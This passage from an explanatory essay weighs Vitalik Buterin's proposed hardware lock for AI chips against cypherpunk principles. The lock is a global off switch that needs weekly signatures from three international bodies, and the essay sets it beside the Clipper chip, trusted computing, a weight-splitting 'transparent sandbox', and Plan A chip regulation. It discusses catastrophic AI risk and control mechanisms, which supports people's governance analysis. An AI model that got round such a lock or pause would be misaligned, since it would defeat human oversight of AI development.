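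The incident channel is the most useful result for a future pause because it could carry the warnings that signers would need. It is still far from an agreement that would let a foreign official switch off either country's chips. Finke notes that governments accepted nuclear inspections after they came to fear nuclear war. The talks suggest that both governments now see some danger in AI, but not that they fear it enough yet to accept an outside veto.

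### Splitting a model between countries

In a November 2026 essay, Buterin described another way to prevent one organization from having full control: a "transparent sandbox" that would split a model's weights (its parameters) between jurisdictions. He was explaining how he would approach safety if he were more convinced that superintelligence was coming and more worried about open models. The sandbox makes most sense in that case, because nobody can split up a model that everyone has already downloaded.

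One way would be to divide the model by layers, the successive steps in which it processes text. A site in one country could run the first third of the layers and send its results to a second country, which would run the next third and send its results to a third country. No site would have the whole model, and any of them could stop it by refusing to run its share. This would have the same effect as the 3-of-3 rule, but only on a single model.

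The distance between the sites would slow each answer. If a trip around the three sites took 0.3 seconds for each fragment of text, an answer of 1,000 fragments would take five minutes. The sites could work on many answers at once, so the model might still be useful for research. A country with two-thirds of the layers might be able to train replacements for the other third at much less than the original cost.

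Secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography, would hide more. Suppose one of the model's weights is 7. Three countries could hold the numbers 5, 9 and 4, which add up to 18 and leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. No two of them could work out the weight, because the third number could be anything from 0 to 10. The three could still calculate with it. To multiply it by 3, each country multiplies its own number by 3, which gives 15, 27 and 12. These add up to 54, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11, as does 21, the product of 7 and 3. A real model also needs operations that the countries can't do separately. These would require them to exchange much more data and would slow the model down considerably.

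The main advantage of splitting a dangerous model over using the lock is that hospitals and universities could still use their own chips. But unless the countries also trained the model jointly, the developer would start with a complete copy, which someone could keep or steal. Splitting a model would also do nothing to stop a rival from training a similar one alone. The lock could slow that rival if it covered the rival's chips, so governments might use a split model for work they wanted to continue under joint control and keep the lock for emergencies.

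## Whether the proposal fits cypherpunk values

The cypherpunks fought an earlier plan to put official keys inside commercial chips, the Clipper chip. The Clinton administration announced it in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen when the law allowed it. Buterin's lock also puts a required component in private hardware and leaves the keys with institutions, although the two chips do very different things.

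### The Clipper chip

Each Clipper chip had a serial number and its own secret key. The government planned to split each key between NIST and the Treasury Department so that neither could use it alone. At the start of a call, the phone would send its chip's serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police with legal authority could record the call, read the serial number, collect both parts of that chip's key, and decrypt the conversation.

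The NSA had designed the encryption method and kept it secret, so outsiders couldn't check it for weaknesses. Cypherpunks also doubted the administration's promise that the chip would stay voluntary. In 1995 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, obtained documents showing that the FBI and other agencies had concluded, before the announcement, that such a scheme would work only if the law required it.

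The chip failed anyway. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a receiving phone checked the block of data with a code that had only 65,536 possible values. A computer trying random blocks would take less than an hour on average to find one that passed. The phones would then encrypt the call as usual, but the police would get nothing they could use. Few customers outside the government bought the phones, and the plan had ended within a few years.

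| | Clipper chip | Buterin's lock |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys | Two agencies of one government | Three international bodies |
| What the keys make possible | Listening to calls | Stopping chips, by not signing |
| Smallest possible target | One telephone | Every locked chip in the world |
| Would the target notice? | No | Yes, and so would everyone else |
| Devices | Telephones | Data-center AI chips |

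The lock avoids most of what cypherpunks objected to in Clipper. It gives nobody access to what a chip is computing, and the signers can't use it against a particular dissident or company. Hughes wanted people to decide for themselves what to reveal, and the weekly signature doesn't require owners to reveal anything. The inspections are less private, because inspectors would need a registry of where the chips are and who owns them.

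The lock is harsher than Clipper in one respect, because a phone with a Clipper chip would have kept working whatever the authorities did with its key, while a locked AI chip stops. Anyone who disliked Clipper and had a personal computer could also use PGP, a free encryption program that Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991. If the few factories that make AI chips all install locks, people who object can do little except buy old chips. The lock therefore needs a stronger justification than Clipper did.

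### Five principles

Nick Szabo, a cypherpunk who designed a forerunner of Bitcoin, argued in 2001 that trusted third parties are security holes. Buterin's proposal adds three such parties, the signers. Owners wouldn't have to trust them with any secrets, but would have to trust them to keep signing. Bitcoin avoids this dependence because if one of the computers that maintain its records shuts down, the others carry on. Under the 3-of-3 rule no signer is replaceable, so the proposal breaks the principle of having no trusted third party.

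The proposal also breaks the principle that people should control their own machines. The classic dispute began around 2002, when Microsoft, Intel and other companies were developing "trusted computing". They wanted personal computers to have a security chip that could prove to outsiders which software was running. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing", because the chip would hold keys that the owner couldn't use and would enforce other people's rules. He warned that computers would regularly download new rules from the internet, and that some functions would stop working if the owner refused them. Buterin's lock would work in much the same way, but with only one rule.

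In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, suggested a compromise that would let a computer's owner make its security chip give outsiders a false report. The chip could still warn the owner about a virus, but a company couldn't use it to dictate which programs the owner ran. An AI lock can't include this override, because owners would use it to keep their chips running during a pause.

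Stallman's movement has been more lenient about business equipment. Version 3 of its main software license, from 2007, requires companies selling consumer devices containing the licensed software to let owners install modified versions, but it exempts equipment sold only for business use. The exemption was a compromise rather than an endorsement of locked machines, but Buterin would make almost the same distinction by locking data-center chips and leaving laptops unlocked.

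It is harder to judge whether the proposal fits the principle that nobody should need permission to build. In a normal week, a developer with locked chips could train any model without applying to anyone or explaining its purpose. A licensing system gives developers less freedom, because an official can ask questions or delay an answer. But during a pause, the developer could build nothing on those chips, so the proposal partly conflicts with the principle for developers. It violates the principle for chipmakers, who would need permission all the time because they couldn't sell an industrial AI chip without the lock or keep inspectors out of their factories.

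Of the cypherpunk values, the proposal best fits equal rules, because the signatures can't favor one owner's locked chips over another's. Older chips without the lock, and armies that order unlocked chips, would make the rules less equal in practice, but governments could narrow those gaps by covering more hardware.

The proposal only partly resists capture, because a captor needs all three signers to keep the chips running but only one to stop them. Capturing a signer gives less power than capturing most government bodies, since a signer can't ruin one person and spare another, as a tax office can. But a captured signer could still use its veto for extortion, so the proposal is in tension with this principle too.

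### Why a cypherpunk might still accept it

The lock does badly if judged only by these principles. But the principles were meant to protect people's freedom, and governments are not the only threat to it. Buterin borrowed the word "empowerment" from Europe's Pirate Parties to describe the aim of d/acc. He means, in part, freedom from interference by private citizens, governments or "superintelligent bots". Someone who accepts this definition has a reason to limit the machines that could produce such bots, just as May had a reason to limit the state.

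Cypherpunks have always disagreed about how far this reasoning goes. May welcomed the prospect of weaker governments, while Hughes wrote of a social contract. Unchained described d/acc as a rebranding of the Ethereum community's left-wing libertarianism, which is suspicious of private monopolies as well as governments. Buterin's essay had noted that many markets turn into natural monopolies. For someone with that outlook, leaving AI alone concentrates power in the company with the most chips.

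AI in data centers is already centralized. The company that owns a data center can cut off any customer, read much of what customers send, and charge as much as they will pay. The lock would give these machines a second off switch, which would be less arbitrary because it couldn't single anyone out.

The lock also uses cryptography to restrain the authorities. The public normally has to trust regulators to apply a rule fairly, but with Buterin's optional proof of publication, the signers couldn't secretly exempt a friend. One of his 2025 aims for d/acc was to keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Dishonest signers could do serious economic damage, but they couldn't use the lock to spy on people or to build a superintelligence that only they controlled.

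This last point addresses one of Buterin's fears. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that AI under nobody's control might kill everyone, but that the naive solution of putting all power into one organization would create "the most powerful Big Brother". He thought his essay had appealed to both sides of the debate partly because he had taken both dangers seriously. The lock gives its three organizations the power to stop AI but not to use it, which keeps their power about as limited as a global off switch allows.

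### A switch that nobody has today

No one can currently stop most of the world's AI chips, and the case against the lock starts from that fact. Governments could raid data centers one at a time, but they would need police, court orders and the cooperation of other countries. These obstacles slow down good governments, but they also protect people from bad ones. The lock would remove many of these obstacles, and the mechanism would already be in place for anyone who later gained influence over the signers.

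Fixed keys would protect existing chips, but companies add computing power so quickly that changing only the new chips would soon matter. This same growth makes the lock useful within a few years. Suppose governments decided five years after the scheme began that new chips should have separate keys for each country, letting the signers stop one country's chips and not another's. If computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it would be under the new rule after one year and 84% after two.

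Pressure to allow exemptions might come from good motives. During a pause, hospitals would ask for their diagnostic tools back, and refusing them would be hard to defend publicly. Exempting hospitals requires a way to identify their chips, but the same method can identify anyone's chips, and armies would ask for exemptions next. Buterin made the signature all-or-nothing to prevent this, but only the treaty and the chips' design would keep it that way.

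Government controls on technology have expanded before. In 1994 the US Congress required telephone companies to build networks that police could tap. The law left out internet services, but in 2005 regulators applied it to broadband and internet calls. The tapping systems also attracted spies. In 2024 American officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into several phone companies and copied information about court-ordered surveillance.

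Restrictions on a technology can also loosen over time. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, but by 2000 it had dropped most of those rules. Companies wanted to sell secure products abroad, and the cypherpunks had shown that the software was spreading despite the rules. The lock would face similar opposition, because AI companies and their customers would lose money every week of a pause. They would probably oppose more frequent pauses, but they might welcome a selective lock that stopped their competitors and not them.

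### Whether locks would reach home computers

Buterin answers the fear that weekly check-ins would spread to consumer devices by saying that consumers would find them too annoying. Microsoft announced a similar requirement in June 2013, saying that its Xbox One games console would stop playing games unless it connected to the internet every 24 hours. Customers were furious, Sony pointed out that its new console had no such requirement, and Microsoft dropped the plan within two weeks.

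The Xbox example supports Buterin only in part, and annoyance would be a poor safeguard. Xbox customers could switch to Sony, but a law that applied to every manufacturer would leave customers no alternative. Many subscription programs already confirm online that the customer has paid, and a phone could collect the signatures just as quietly. Its owner would notice only if the signatures failed to arrive one week. The check would annoy people who spend long periods offline, such as sailors, but they are a small group and a government could give them a longer deadline.

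The line between industrial and consumer hardware has already moved once, when US export rules aimed at data centers expanded within a year to cover a gaming graphics card. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China, and Nvidia designed weaker versions that fell just outside the limits. A year later the government widened the rules to cover those versions, and the new limits also covered the RTX 4090, a consumer gaming card. Nvidia then made a slower 4090 for China, while Americans could still buy the original.

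Locked chips could also reach homes without any change in the law. Data centers replace their equipment every few years, and hobbyists buy some of what they discard. Someone who bought a used AI chip in 2034 would need weekly permission from three international bodies to run it at home. The signers could solve this by publishing a final message that permanently unlocks chips above a certain age, but then a future pause would leave more computing power running.

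Critics raised similar worries about Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections, and either country could eventually halt the chips in data centers. Critics called this an Orwellian dystopia. Scott Alexander (2026) replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that it was ordinary industrial regulation.

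Alexander compared it to the American rules for Xanax, an anxiety drug that can be addictive. Factories and pharmacies must register and be inspected, but a month's supply still costs about $14, and people who have nothing to do with the drug hardly notice the rules. AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. He guessed that Plan A would take the chip industry from about average to among the most regulated 5% of American industries, and raise prices by perhaps a few percent. The comparison works better for the inspections than for the off switch. Alexander acknowledged that paperwork sometimes leaves patients without their medicine, and with an off switch, one such failure could stop every data center at once.

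He has good evidence on home hardware for the near future. An H100 costs about $40,000, so people can be confident that a cheaper laptop or phone doesn't contain one. Linking many small chips is a poor substitute. The largest successful training run on scattered computers reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret.

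However, Plan A could eventually restrict consumer devices too. If the production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double from its current level, governments might limit and tax it, require manufacturers to redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, or do both. Alexander expects that point to come in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if AI causes an economic boom. He presents the restrictions as a modest burden, since people would pay a tax rather than apply for a license. But they also confirm the critics' suspicion that a careful plan for controlling data centers already includes a later step for controlling devices in people's homes.

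Some of his readers feared that step most. One wanted no restrictions on anything that could run from an ordinary American wall socket. Such a socket supplies at most about 1,800 watts, enough for two H100 chips, so this rule would exempt small numbers of the chips that Buterin wants to lock. Others doubted that anyone could make a chip unable to train AI, because graphics and AI both depend on multiplying tables of numbers. They expected manufacturers to design chips just below any threshold and regulators to keep lowering it, as happened with the export rules. Other readers replied that AI chips differ measurably from gaming cards, and that laws draw arbitrary lines all the time.

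Both groups have a point, but about different periods. Data centers are now so much more powerful than home computers that a lock on industrial chips can work without affecting personal machines. Once home computers can run dangerous models, governments will have to extend the lock to them or let it become ineffective. Buterin calls the lock a temporary stopgap, which suggests that he would let it lapse, but nothing in his outline requires governments to do so.

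An expiry date would help more than annoyance would. Chipmakers could build the first locks to stop requiring signatures after ten years, and governments that wanted to continue would have to negotiate a new agreement and manufacture new chips. The lock would need a source for the current date that owners couldn't set forward, such as a blockchain.

Alexander's other main argument is that people already live with more surveillance than Plan A would add. Banks report suspicious payments, and in January 2026, he writes, the US government began requiring some chipmakers to check the identities of their customers' customers, and hardly anyone complained. This is a good reply to people who accept those rules and object only to Plan A, but not to cypherpunks, who have opposed financial surveillance for more than thirty years and can object to both.

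A cypherpunk would probably prefer Buterin's lock to Plan A in most respects. Plan A would make developers publish basic facts about their training runs. After 2030 it would also ban new open-weight models, which Alexander counts as a real loss of freedom. The lock requires neither. But Plan A does more to spread power in the long run, because the lock would only pause the race and then let the same companies resume it. Plan A would make companies publish their research methods and give smaller countries a share of the computing power. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

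### Accelerationists and libertarians

On March 25, 2026, Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who promoted e/acc under the pseudonym "Beff Jezos" until Forbes revealed his name in 2023. In a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), they discussed open source, open hardware and running AI on people's own machines for about 18 minutes, and whether to slow AI down for about eight.

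A central question in the debate was whether anyone can steer technological progress. If nobody can, a hardware lock would only hold back the people who obey it and let everyone else shape the future. Buterin agrees that restraint can't work forever, so he and e/acc disagree about whether it can work for a year or two. His example of nuclear weapons suggests that it can work for much longer when a technology needs rare materials and large factories, as advanced AI chips do.

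Verdon also has a practical interest in the answer, because his company, Extropic, designs unusual AI chips that use random electrical noise. A rule written around Nvidia's products might not cover such chips, while a broader rule that did would make a startup add a lock and admit inspectors before it had sold much. Nvidia could meet those requirements far more easily. Buterin criticized California's SB-1047 for fitting the AI of its day too closely, and a legal definition of "industrial-scale AI hardware" could have the same fault.

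Eddy Lazzarin, the chief technology officer of a16z crypto, took part in the debate and opposes a pause. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) lists a separate episode in which he makes "The Case Against an AI Pause". Opponents of a pause can build much of their case from Buterin's own views that delaying technology does enormous harm, that central authorities are often the source of the danger, and that whoever cheats will get ahead. Someone who holds all three views can justify even a short pause only if the risk of not pausing is large.

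Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm a16z with Marc Andreessen, objects on principle. He told a Biden administration official that regulating AI means regulating math (Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues, 2026, *Ben Horowitz*). The cypherpunks used the same argument in the 1990s. American law restricted the export of encryption software but not of books, so MIT Press printed the source code of PGP as a book, which anyone could carry abroad and scan. After that, it was hard to argue that the same text was a weapon when saved on a disk.

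The math argument is strong against rules on software but weaker against rules on hardware. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, an essay by a critic of AI regulation, argues that restricting software or publications would take close surveillance of engineers and researchers, while limits on hardware are much more feasible without overriding individual rights. The essay adds that governments can apply an objective measure, such as the total number of calculations, fairly to every company. A licensing agency would tend to favor established companies over startups. Buterin's lock is even simpler because it doesn't count or classify calculations. It would stop weather forecasts as well as AI research, but because it doesn't distinguish between them, no official would have to look at anyone's math.

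Much of the remaining disagreement is about the size of the danger. In the 2024 interview, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8 or 9%, slightly lower than the year before. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, called a figure near 10% almost the most inconvenient one, because the benefits of fast progress would outweigh a risk of one in 10,000, while carrying on as now would be crazy if the risk were one in two. Two cypherpunks with the same values could therefore disagree about the lock if one thinks the risk is a thousand times larger than the other does.

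### Buterin's work on local AI and open hardware

Buterin has put more effort into technology that gives people control of their own machines than into the lock, which remains an outline. In a September 2025 essay, he argued that software, hardware and even biotechnology should be open, meaning that anyone can study, copy and change the design, and verifiable, meaning that people, ideally the users themselves, can check that the product matches the design. He warned that if a device might contain a back door, people are left asking whether they trust its maker.

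By this standard, a lock inside a secret chip design would be unacceptable, because owners would have to take Nvidia's and the signers' word that it did nothing except check three signatures. An open design would let anyone study the lock, but they would still need to know that the factory had followed the design. Cutting chips open would verify only the chips that inspectors destroyed.

A gentler method is to photograph the circuits through the back of a working chip, which is possible because silicon is partly transparent to infrared light. The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has done this with a modified camera. The H100 fits 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimeters, so one of Petrie's security blocks, with 40,000 transistors, would be a square about 20 micrometers wide. Infrared images can show details about one micrometer across, so owners might be able to confirm that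 the blocks were in the right places. But they couldn't see individual transistors, and would still depend on inspectors to rule out a small hidden change.

Open hardware and the lock depend on each other more than they conflict. A lock that nobody can verify would be another Clipper chip. But openness doesn't restore owners' control, because they could read the whole design and still be unable to switch the lock off.

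In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Buterin described how he runs AI on his own equipment. He wrote it because AI had shifted from chatbots, which answer a question, to agents, which work on a task for a long time and use hundreds of tools. An agent needs access to far more of its user's life than a chatbot does, so sending everything to a company's servers is riskier. He warned readers not to copy his setup and assume it was secure, and called it a starting point for a field that "desperately needs to exist".

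Local AI also softens one of the lock's worst effects. During a pause, people with a capable model on a home computer could keep using it, while customers of online services might lose theirs. The more people run their own models, the less a pause would hurt them and the less power the signers would have over daily life. For a cypherpunk, this is the best argument that local AI and the lock belong together, because the lock would mainly restrict companies with data centers.

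It also makes the lock less effective. Local AI depends on open-weight models, and no signature can recall a model once people have downloaded it. In his November 2026 reply to Alexander, Buterin expressed sympathy for the labs that publish such models, in China and elsewhere. American companies accuse some of these labs of "distillation attacks", which means training their models on the answers of a competitor's model. Buterin found it hard to take the label seriously. According to EconoTimes, he wants wider access to open-weight AI.

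Buterin can support both the hardware pause and open models as long as published models aren't dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, or defenses keep up with them. If an open model did become that dangerous, a pause would come too late for the copies already on home computers.
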